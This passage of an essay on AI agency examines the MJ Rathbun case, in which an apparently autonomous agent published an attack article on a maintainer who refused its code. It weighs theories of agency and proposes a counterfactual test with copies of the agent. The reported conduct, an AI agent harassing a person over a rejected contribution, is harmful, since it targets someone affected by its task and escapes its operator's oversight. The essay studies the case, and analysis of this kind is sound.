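The Rathbun article is a problem for this reply. Shambaugh and thousands of readers understood it as an attack, with a target and an apparent aim, days before they knew anything about the operator. Once the operator came forward, the article made less sense as part of the operator's project, because attacking maintainers is a bad way to get them to accept bug fixes. If the agent was an arm, it is hard to say what the octopus was trying to do. Figà-Talamanca could answer that readers recognised the attack because people often write such articles, and that copying a pattern from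 people doesn't give the agent a purpose. That may be true, but then the article's meaning comes from the way people quarrel online and hardly at all from the agent's user.

His alternative to "agent", "responsive and contested scaffolds", fits AI systems better. He means structures that people build to help them do things, which react partly by themselves and make it hard to settle whose action the result was. This describes the dispute over MJ Rathbun very well but doesn't resolve it.

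In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give one another, rather than something an individual person or machine has. This status varies with the observer and the situation, so they think it makes no sense to say that AI models are gaining agency. They argue that we should instead ask when people begin to treat a system as an agent that can answer for what it does, and who benefits.

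The reactions to MJ Rathbun support part of this. Under Shambaugh's posts, one commenter described a conscious mind with hurt feelings and another insisted that there was "NO ONE THERE". The operator also benefited from the word "decided", since "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to write the article sounds much better than "I don't know what my program did while I wasn't looking". But whether the operator sent the agent an instruction on the night of the article doesn't depend on how anybody sees the agent. A theory of how people assign agency can explain the argument that followed, but we can't use it to determine which of the three explanations is true.

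### Testing for something like an intention

We may learn more by measuring particular features of a system than by asking whether it is an agent. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* replaces that yes-or-no question with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Chai and Railton also describe agents by a profile of capacities, but Dung's list is useful here because it shows what OpenClaw added to the models. Basic ChatGPT scores very low on autonomy, since it waits for a prompt, and on efficacy, since somebody else has to act on its text. Timed reminders and its own blog raised MJ Rathbun's score on both, without any change to the models' weights.

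Intentionality is the demanding dimension. On Dung's account, a system can act for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then endorse or revise them. MJ Rathbun wrote that it had been wrong, but the apology alone doesn't show that it had reconsidered anything, since a language model can produce an apology because apologies usually follow criticism.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues suggest a way to infer something like an intention from a system's behaviour, without relying on what the system says about itself. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) starts from the idea that someone who acts to get a result would have no need to act if the result were certain anyway. A man who takes an umbrella to stay dry will leave it at home if he is sure to stay dry without it. So if we guarantee a result and the system then has no more reason to choose the same action, the result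 was part of what it was aiming at. The test does not depend on whether the system is conscious.

We could try this with copies of MJ Rathbun. Half would receive Shambaugh's refusal unchanged, and the other half would receive it with a note that another maintainer had already accepted the code. If the second group stopped writing articles about him, the attack was probably a means of getting the code accepted. If the second group wrote as many as the first, the attack was probably a reaction to the refusal, or just what a model tends to write when it is instructed not to stand down. Running the copies with OpenClaw's default file as well would show how much of the attack came from Rathbun's version.

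The result would affect how to divide the blame. If copies with the default file also attacked Shambaugh, the operator could fairly say that the problem began with the models or with OpenClaw. If only copies with Rathbun's file did so, the operator would have to explain how the file came to have those contents. The experiment would need the model and the version of the file that were in use on the night of the article. Shambaugh asked for the file's history before the operator came forward. He received a single version, and the operator could not say when its most important lines had appeared.
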